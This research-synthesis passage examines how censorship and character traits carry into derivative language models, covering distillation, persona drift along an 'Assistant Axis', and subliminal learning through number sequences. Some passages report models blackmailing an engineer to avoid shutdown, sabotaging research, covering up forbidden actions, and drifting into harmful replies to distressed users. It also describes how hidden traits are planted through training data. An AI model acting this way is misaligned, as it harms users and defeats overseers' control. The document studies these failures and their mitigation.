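To test the effect of state-scripted text, the team continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that they chose this model because its training data had contained little or no Chinese state media. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean no difference. After 64,000 articles, it described China as democratic and used the party's phrase "people's democracy", while the original called China an autocracy.

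As controls, Waight and colleagues also trained copies on other state-controlled news and on general Chinese web text. The scripted news had the largest effect and the general text the smallest, so the content mattered, not only the language. The effect was strongest when the team asked questions in Chinese, but it also appeared in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

This shows that text alone can change a model's political answers, without example conversations or rewards. It is less clear that the same text would have this effect in ordinary pretraining, where it would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. The team added the articles at the end, as an operator does when it continues pretraining a downloaded model. The experiment therefore supports the last-trainer view and the pretraining view about equally.

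Tests of commercial models help to fill this gap. Human annotators compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, their ratings didn't differ meaningfully from chance. OpenAI has no legal duty to favour the Chinese government, so the most likely source of the difference is the Chinese text in the model's training data. Waight and colleagues also found that, across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it fits the same explanation.

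Bladon and Bent's figures also give it some support. All seven of their base models moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, by between 0.06 and 0.81 points. If language made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction only one time in 64. The shifts are small compared with the 3.06 points that post-training added to Qwen. The team also had Claude translate the accounts in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style might itself prompt a more favourable answer.

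*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports a different political trait that survives post-training. It measures the probability a base model assigns to writing from various political parties, and how well the instruction-tuned version translates such writing. The tuned version's translations tended to be worse for parties whose writing the base model had assigned a lower probability. The paper concludes that a model's fairness to parties comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

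These findings are compatible because they concern different traits. A model's familiarity with a party's language, and how warmly it describes a government in that government's own language, seem to depend on its pretraining text. Qwen chose China's side in a dispute only after post-training. Refusals probably also come from post-training, since the rules set an exact target for them and a model that only continues text is unlikely to decline a question.

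### Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi tested whether this behaviour survives an operator's training. They identified 19 open models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by July 2025, and tested four of the Qwen-based ones alongside 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They asked 300 questions about overthrowing the state, harming national security and dividing the country, taken from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the requirements.

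A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer", and as a reservation if it contained one such as "as an AI language model". The Chinese models refused or expressed reservations 40.7% of the time, the Japanese derivatives 11.7% and the Llama models 5.8%. These rates alone are not enough to conclude that Japanese training removes most of the censorship and leaves a little in every model.

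The individual scores don't support that reading. Two of the four derivatives scored 0% and one scored 11%. The fourth scored 35.7%, nearly as high as a typical Chinese model, and accounts for about three-quarters of the average.

The other two averages are no more representative of the individual models. Llama 2 13B, which scored 21.3%, accounts for almost all of the Western average. The Chinese models ranged from 0% for Baichuan 7B to 67% for Qwen 1.5 14B. All four derivatives came from Qwen, so the nine Qwen models, which averaged about 54%, are a fairer comparison than the whole Chinese group.

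An operator needs to know how far a derivative differs from its own parent, but can't work this out because Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four derivatives. The one that scored 35.7% lost a fifth of the behaviour if it came from Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 44.7%, but nearly half if it came from the original Qwen 14B, which scored 64.7%.

The derivatives that scored zero are even harder to interpret. All four derivatives had continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone doesn't explain why two refused and two didn't. The difference may come from the starting checkpoint, though this is a guess. The list of 19 derivatives includes a rinna model built on Qwen-7B and an ABEJA model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that Japanese companies start from both base models and chat models. A derivative of a base model would never have had Alibaba's refusal training, so its zero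 would not show that anyone had removed it.

Counting refusal phrases also misses much of the censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censors and three American models answer. R1 refused outright on only 2.7% of them and gave a stock answer praising China or its official position on the rest. A program looking for apologies would probably have counted most of those stock answers as uncensored. One of the Japanese derivatives gave the same kind of answer when asked about organising division within Taiwan's democratic movement, citing the Chinese constitution and calling Taiwan "an inseparable part of China".

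Ito and Takaguchi capped replies at 100 tokens, so a refusal that came after a long opening would not have counted either. But they read individual replies and judged that two of the derivatives had lost much of their political character. The zeros are therefore probably not just a failure of the method, although a few short replies are weak evidence that a model is uncensored.

The method can also overcount censorship. One question asks how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence, and a model with ordinary safety training might refuse to help spread falsehoods about any subject. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the Japanese models' refusals may have come from safety data that the Japanese companies added.

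The quoted replies are better evidence of inheritance than the percentages. In the derivative that scored 35.7%, the answer to the Uyghur question was that the independence movement violates Chinese law. A Japanese developer is unlikely to have added that objection, so at least some of Alibaba's political training evidently survived.

The test did not measure how often a Japanese customer would encounter this censorship, because the questions were in simplified Chinese and the models were told to answer in Chinese. Censorship can vary widely by language. Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts and found that R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. In the CEIAS test, GLM-5's rate on the most sensitive topics was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin. Training on Japanese text may have changed a model's Japanese answers more than its Chinese ones, so the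 rates in Japanese could be much lower.

### Distillation from DeepSeek

An operator can also distil a Chinese model into a different one. DeepSeek did this when it used about 800,000 samples from R1 to train six smaller models, four built on Qwen and two on Llama. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. The models' censorship rates ranged from 0.15% to 0.30%, or about 15 to 30 replies each.

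R1 censored its replies to all of these prompts because the team chose only prompts that it censored. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, is a fairer comparison. It censored about 13% of its replies, still far more than any of the distilled models. The distilled models censored few replies, most of them about Tiananmen Square. In one, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 before refusing. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored samples may have slipped into the training data.

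R1 skips its usual reasoning when it censors, so a dataset of worked reasoning would tend to leave out censored replies. That could explain why the distilled models didn't learn censorship from R1. The four built on Qwen also showed no sign of Alibaba's political training. DeepSeek's model cards list base versions of Qwen as their starting points, so they had never received that training. DeepSeek's later distilled version of Qwen3-8B does censor. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a political feature in it, and it censored less when they subtracted that feature.

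A second experiment did include censored replies in the training data, and few were needed to make the model censor. Naseh and colleagues took 1,000 reasoning examples, added some prompts about Taiwan with R1's censored answers, and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the mixture. With 10 such prompts, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%, while its results on maths and science problems changed little. The model also began censoring answers on other sensitive topics that weren't in the added prompts.

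A business that distils a Chinese model without reading the data could therefore end up with a censored model after training on a few dozen replies. But the student in this experiment was a Chinese chat model that Alibaba had probably already trained on similar answers. The experiment may have mostly revived behaviour the student had already learned, and an American student model might need more examples.

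CTGT, an American AI company, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. In July 2026, it tested the teacher and student models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair, for instance, matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posted the details on the forum Hacker News as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

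The pairs are an improvement on counting refusals, because a model that is cautious about every atrocity will score the same on both halves of a pair. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with a sample of human scores (0.948). On the main political pairs, the teacher's answers about China differed from its other answers by 45 points. For every student, this difference stayed within one point of the starting model's.

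The result is convincing for this case, which is an easy one. The training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and several people on the forum objected that nobody should expect training on finance to pass on views about Tiananmen. Gorlla replied that this was the point of the test. Earlier research had found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, though mainly when both start from the same weights, which GPT-OSS and DeepSeek do not. The training was also light, with only 176 examples for one stage and 181 for another, according to a passage from CTGT's write-up quoted in the discussion.

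Albergotti (2026) reported the findings for the news site Semafor in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, noting that they cover a single pairing of models and don't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The headline is misleading, because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship to undo. CTGT has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which hesitate to use anything connected with a Chinese model. According to Albergotti, the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese ones, and CTGT has published its prompts and code so that others can repeat the test.

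### The comparison nobody has made

Censorship has appeared in models that started from weights a Chinese developer had already given political training, or whose new training data contained censored replies. At least one of the Japanese derivatives very probably started from such weights. Naseh and colleagues' modified Qwen did too, and its new training data also contained censored replies. Neither condition applied to CTGT's student models. None of DeepSeek's six distilled models started from a Chinese chat model, and their training data contained at most a few censored replies. Pretraining text seems to add a milder pro-China bias, which is most visible when the user writes in Chinese and can also affect American models.

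On this account, the House chairmen are partly right. A company that adapts a Chinese chat model for customer service, and never trains it on politics, should expect the model to keep some of the original developer's political answers. A company that starts from a Chinese base model, or uses a Chinese model only to write finance problems, has much less reason to expect this. But no study has tested the account directly. Bladon and Bent compared base models with chat models but tested no derivatives, while Ito and Takaguchi tested derivatives that readers can't match with their parent models.

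In the missing experiment, an operator would train the base and chat versions of one Chinese model on the same data, such as Japanese text and instructions. A Llama model trained on the same data would show how many refusals come from that data. All of the models, including the untouched originals, would answer matched pairs of questions in Japanese, English and Chinese, and researchers would count recited official positions as well as refusals. The developer's post-training would be the cause if only the model built on the chat version censored its answers, but the base model would be the likelier source if both newly trained Chinese models did.

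The missing distillation experiment would pair a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student and use training data that never mentions politics. Gorlla said CTGT planned to try this next with a model such as Qwen. The larger experiment is also feasible with Qwen 2.5, since Alibaba has released both versions. Only Moonshot could run it with Kimi K2.5, the model behind Composer 2.

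## How well a trained character holds in use and under further training

A test of a model's character covers the model at one point in time, with the questions the tester chose. After release, users will word those questions differently, and some will have long or emotional conversations with the model. The operator or a customer may also train it further on data unrelated to character.

A trait that survives rewording may not survive further fine-tuning. In Vo and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3, favourite answers that stayed the same under rewording were no less likely to change under further fine-tuning than those that depended on the wording.

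### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists have well-tested questionnaires for human personality, so researchers often give them to language models. Most measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and distress). The model rates how well a statement such as "I make friends easily" describes it. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) cites some studies that found stable or distinct profiles, and others in which the answers were unreliable, followed patterns unlike people's, or gave different results on different questionnaires.

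*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes the answers steadier. The study used small or older models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-3.5, and 2,467 personal essays whose writers had been scored high or low on each of the five traits. The models answered the questionnaire in three formats, with a number, a phrase or a letter. Fine-tuning on the essays reduced the spread of the answers by about 15% to 33%.

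This result is weaker than it sounds. The paper calls the same figures variances in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are variances, the largest reduction narrows the typical spread by only about 18%. The spread would also shrink if the model had learned to give middling answers to every statement, which would not make its character more consistent.

The fine-tuned models rarely reproduced a whole personality profile. Five traits, each either high or low, give 32 possible profiles, and the team tested each model on all of them. The best models got three profiles right, while guessing would get one right on average. Guessing would get three or more right about one time in thirteen, and the team tried dozens of combinations of model and training method, so chance could explain the best scores. Gemma 7B also got three right before any fine-tuning.

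Rajput and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated their success by scoring one trait at a time. That is fair, but the full-profile score is harsh. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time would get all five right only 8% of the time if the errors were independent, or two or three profiles in 32. The models may therefore have learned a little about single traits. The essays were also a poor source, since people writing freely reveal little about how they would answer a questionnaire. Maiya and colleagues had much more success when they wrote out each persona's traits and trained on replies that displayed them.

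A questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which may not match what it does. Some of its statements apply only to someone with a body or a social life. A model trained to be wordy may not give the single letter that the scoring program expects. A model playing an anxious character might deny being anxious.

A model's self-description can agree with its behaviour. Adapters trained with a version of Maiya and colleagues' method to raise or lower one Big Five trait in Llama 3.1 8B changed both the model's questionnaire answers and an AI judge's ratings of its ordinary writing. But the training also had side effects that an operator would not expect from the trait labels. A control adapter, whose constitution told the model not to vary on any of the five traits, still changed how often the model apologised to users who had wrongly corrected it, by almost as much as the high-agreeableness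 adapter did. An operator who measured only the intended trait would have missed this.

### Locating the Assistant in a model's activations

Researchers can also look for a model's current persona in its activations, without relying on how the model describes itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role.

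A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the team discarded the replies that didn't play it at all. To get vectors for each role, they averaged the middle layer's activations over the remaining replies, treating full and partial role-play separately. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

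The largest of these directions was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary replies, projected onto this direction, fell almost at the consultants' end. On the other main directions, the Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as a simple difference:

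```
axis = average activation as the default Assistant
       − average of the vectors for full role-play
```

The axis measures how far a model is from its usual persona. To check this, the team added the axis to the models' activations or subtracted it. Models pushed away from the Assistant became more willing to take on a role completely. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba's laboratory, but after a push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

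### The axis in base models

If the axis existed before assistant training, every derivative of a base model would start with it. When Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's role-played replies through the Gemma base model and repeated the analysis, they found nearly the same main directions. The base model evidently distinguishes the same kinds of character when it processes text, though this doesn't show which one it would produce by default.

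The researchers also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. Base models don't take turns in a conversation, so they were given openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When the models were pushed towards the Assistant end, their continuations described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and far fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Friendly, kind or helpful self-descriptions also became more common in both models. Outgoing and anxious self-descriptions became less common in Gemma, as did creative and curious ones in Llama.

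Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters already in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later. Steering can supply content a model never had, as Kassem and colleagues showed with a false oven temperature. But if the axis had only carried over the chat model's Assistant, one might expect the base models to describe themselves as AI systems more than as therapists.

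The roles' positions on the main direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of the three chat models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, although three companies had pretrained them separately. This supports the view that post-training selects a character, and it limits how much the choice of base model can matter. The models differed more in the traits closest to their Assistants, which were calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. Those differences may not come from pretraining, because all three models had also been through their developers' assistant training.

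### Persona drift

Lu and colleagues use the term "persona drift" for a model's movement away from the Assistant during a conversation. To measure it, they had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

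A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the Assistant. Messages that disclosed distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved it away.

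A model can therefore return to its trained character during a conversation. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about how to research investments, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the team's attempts.

Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely, though it isn't harmful in itself. Qwen, Llama and Gemma each answered an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers, so the axis can show that a model has left its usual character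 but not which character it has taken on.

Some failures happened when the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. Qwen told a user who believed it was becoming conscious, and whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality". At the end of a long conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Researchers or other AI models played the users in these case studies, so it is unknown how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The three chat models were also smaller than the leading ones of the time and did no extended reasoning before answering.

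The risk of a model drifting out of character depends on the product. A coding assistant such as Composer 2 mostly gets the kind of request that kept these models in character, while a companion or counselling service built on the same weights would get the kind that made them drift. A character set by a prompt may also be less durable than a trained one. In a small test with Llama 3.1 8B, a system prompt that lowered the model's openness had lost its effect by the end of 15 turns, while an adapter trained for the same purpose kept working.

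### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop drift while the model was running, with a method they call activation capping. Let *h* be the activation at some layer, *v* the axis scaled to length one, and τ a threshold. The product *h·v* is the model's position on the axis:

```
if h·v < τ:    replace h with  h + (τ − h·v)·v
otherwise:     leave h unchanged
```

If the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the method adds two units along the axis. The rest of the activation stays the same, and the method doesn't affect a model that is already close enough to the Assistant. The team set the threshold near the Assistant's average position and applied the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

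Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a malicious persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so performance on new ones would probably be somewhat worse. Before capping, the malicious-persona prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three chat models, so a 60% reduction would leave them succeeding between 26% and 35% of the time. When the team replayed the conversations with the distressed and deluded users, the capped models encouraged the users to seek support from other people.

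An operator with a model's weights could use this method without retraining the model, but a customer who reaches the model only through a hosting company could not. Lu and colleagues tested only the developers' own chat models, not models derived from them. An axis taken from the original model might no longer fit after an operator trains it further, and the operator would then need to extract a new one.

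### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Training can change a trait even when the data contain nothing about it. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how a student model picks up a teacher's hidden preferences. As a control, they fine-tuned five chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on number sequences or worked maths problems from a teacher given no preference. They tracked how likely each model was to name a particular animal when asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

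Some of the animals' probabilities rose anyway, some fell, and some spiked and then fell back. The more likely an animal was at the start, the more its probability fluctuated during training, with a correlation of 0.83 for the maths data and 0.87 for the number sequences.

The changes were small despite these correlations. For an animal that starts at 20%, the fitted slopes imply typical changes of about 1.5 percentage points with the maths data and 0.3 with the number sequences. The average change over all the animals was close to zero. The team averaged three runs, so a single model might change more.

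The correlations may also be largely arithmetic. If training shifts the log-odds of an answer by a small amount δ, its probability *p* changes by about

```
p · (1 − p) · δ
```

A log-odds change (δ) of 0.1 moves a 1% preference by 0.1 percentage points and a 20% preference by 1.6 points. Strong preferences would therefore fluctuate more in percentage points even if training disturbed the log-odds of every preference equally, so the result doesn't show that a strong preference is easier to lose.

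Favourite animals are also a narrow sample of character. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to study misalignment in the same way but couldn't reliably transfer it to their student models. They say their results offer no insight into safety-relevant traits.

Huang and colleagues and Bach and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions tends to weaken refusals. Instruction data may have nothing to do with safety, but nearly every example shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so training on them encourages compliance over refusal.

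The style of the training data can also carry over to unrelated questions. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on maths solutions that another model had written in French, then asked it unrelated questions in English. On average over the run, 74.6% of its answers were in French, up from 5.5% before training. The team then added a penalty for moving away from the original model, which was strongest at the start of training and fell to zero by the end. This kept French answers at 5.5%, but the model solved 51.8% of the maths problems instead of 59.1%. An operator can limit some unintended changes this way, but has to decide how much of the intended improvement to give up.

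### How far trained character generalises

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so a trained character has to extend to new ones. Anthropic's Claude 4 models showed how this can fail. Almost all their training in good conduct used ordinary conversations, and they behaved much worse in staged scenarios where they acted on their own with software tools. In one scenario, a model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him to prevent this.

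*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing misconduct through training, using tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its average rate of misconduct on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

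A very different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice, matched the result from 85 million tokens of staged scenarios with just 3 million tokens. This result depended on the quality of the advice. The team had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate was 19%.

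Training on scenarios close to the test improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in a broader audit, while the advice data improved both. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the staged scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

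Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets to find ones that worked unusually well. Their less successful datasets fit Lindsey's description.

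The persona selection model may explain why the datasets differ. An honest character and one that has learned to recognise a certain kind of test are about equally likely to produce thousands of examples of refusing to blackmail people, so those examples do little to favour the honest character. Reasoned advice on many different dilemmas is much harder to explain as a narrow habit. Kutasov and colleagues' results with more varied training also fit this explanation. When they added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to ordinary safety conversations, performance on the staged tests improved faster, even though the conversations never required the tools.

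Success on one unfamiliar test also doesn't guarantee success on the next. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the staged dilemmas, and Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since. But Lindsey's update, seven months later, says that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. He cites these incidents as one reason his team is doing more work on the causes of misconduct.

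A trained character can also be attached to a name. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario called it something other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Companies that build on another company's model usually give their product a new name. If open models behave the same way, renaming the assistant could weaken its character before any further training, and a developer who tests only under the original name wouldn't notice.

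Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvements last through more training. They trained several versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then ran reinforcement learning on them. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead. But this reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it would have supported the earlier training rather than weakened it.

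In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to counter ten failings, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the project that this team, too, didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

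Cursor trained Composer 2 this way. The closest evidence comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's copies of OLMo-2-1B, which refused fewer harmful requests after reinforcement learning on arithmetic alone. Those copies had only ordinary safety training. The richer kind that Kutasov and colleagues recommend might last longer.

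## Traits passed between models through generated training data

A derivative can also acquire traits from text that another model wrote. Operators train on such text to make a cheaper copy of a large model, to transfer a particular skill, or to make up for a lack of human examples. A trait can pass to the derivative even when the text contains no visible sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Reading the text and removing anything objectionable therefore may not prevent the transfer.

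The effect matters for inheritance because it is strongest when the two models share an ancestor, at least with data such as lists of numbers. Two companies that build on the same checkpoint may therefore more easily pick up traits that the other has added. Some training methods make a common ancestor likely. Maiya and colleagues had each model write part of its own training data, and Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, note that trainers often start a distilled student from weights derived from the teacher's.

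### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves an animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

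After training on the teacher's numbers, the student names the teacher's favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, but not when the student and teacher had different base models. Preferences also shift a little when the data carry no signal, so later studies compare each student with a control trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

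A student model may pick up the subject of its teacher's preference without picking up the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B students on numbers from teachers told either to love cats or to hate them. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named cats in 8% of answers. Students of cat-loving teachers did so in 42%, and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%. The result was different for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3% when the teacher hated it.

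The student may also acquire a related trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the log probability of each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in the student. The teacher's own answer gained the most in 24.7% of 900 cases, compared with 3.3% expected by chance. Much of the remaining gain went to related answers.

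### Why a shared start should help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that begin with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards a trait, and the student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some unrelated task. To a first approximation, the student's step can't move it away from the trait and will usually move it closer.

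The reasoning takes a few lines. Let *g* be the gradient of the trait's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Let *J* be a table of how much each output on the unrelated task changes when each weight changes. After the teacher moves by Δ_T, its outputs differ from the student's by about *J*·Δ_T. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves it by Δ_S:

```
teacher's step:                 Δ_T = −ε · g
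student's step:                 Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · (J · Δ_T)
change in student's trait loss: g · Δ_S = −(η/ε) · |J · Δ_T|²
```

A square is never negative, so the loss on the trait falls, or stays the same if the teacher's step had no effect on the outputs the student copies.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher's weights move by (3, 1). If the change in the unrelated output equals the change in the first weight minus the change in the second, the teacher's output rises by 2, and the student's weights move in proportion to (2, −2). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the student's overall movement still has a positive component along the teacher's step (3×2 − 1×2 = 4).

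A student with different starting weights has its own *J*. If its output depended on the two weights in the opposite way, the same correction would move the student by (−2, 2), away from the teacher. The theorem therefore doesn't cover models with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule out transfer between them.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the many steps of real training. It finds that the exact guarantee breaks down as the weights drift, although part of the helpful effect remains. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) finds that transfer in small networks first rises as the teacher moves away from the shared starting point, then falls as it moves further.

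Kitkana and Arora tested the mechanism in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit in training, but it classified 55% of them correctly on average over 100 runs, where guessing would get about 10%. At 78% of training steps, copying the teacher also made the student better at classifying digits, though only very slightly. When the researchers removed the part of each step that affected digit classification, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

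They also tried the fading penalty that Yanagisawa and colleagues had used to prevent unwanted French answers. It lowered accuracy only to 49%, because the student caught up as the penalty weakened.

### Transfer without a shared start

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that a shared starting point is not necessary for traits to pass between models. The team used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, in versions that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Some released versions had the same initial weights despite their labels, so the team pretrained replacements. These are base models, so the team fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher then wrote number lists, and the students trained on 10,000 of them.

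The team ran thousands of combinations of teachers, students and training settings, and most combinations of different models had little or no effect. Because an average would hide the few that worked, the team counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal. It then calculated the gain for those runs only, as the student's probability minus that of the control trained with the same settings.

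| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
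| OLMo: different initial weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

When both properties differed in Pythia, 19% of runs beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, that share would have exceeded about 2% only one time in twenty. The median gain was 0.8 points, counting only the runs that beat every control. Transfer between unlike models is therefore real but usually small.

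The Pythia medians overstate the benefit of shared initial weights because they pool four animals in different proportions. Dogs, which transferred most strongly, account for 63% of the successful runs in the second row but only 19% in the fourth. Shared initial weights still helped in Pythia. For dogs alone, the median gain was 10.4 points with shared initial weights and 5.6 with neither property shared, and 54% of runs succeeded compared with 14%. In the OLMo models, which have about a billion parameters and which the team tested only with elephants, sharing the initial weights alone gave no detectable advantage.

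The "same model" rows apply to two derivatives of one checkpoint, which share everything up to the point where their operators took over. These pairs had by far the largest gains in both families. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters belong to one family but can't share initial weights, and only 18% of runs between them beat every control, with a median gain of 1.9 points. Training a small model on the output of a larger one from the same developer may therefore give results closer to those of the unlike pairs than the shared brand name suggests.

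How strongly a model passed on traits was also separate from how readily it picked them up. Some Pythia checkpoints worked well as teachers but poorly as students, and reversing the roles within a pair could change the result considerably. A developer who trains a model on its own output and finds little transfer can't assume that the same output won't affect other models.

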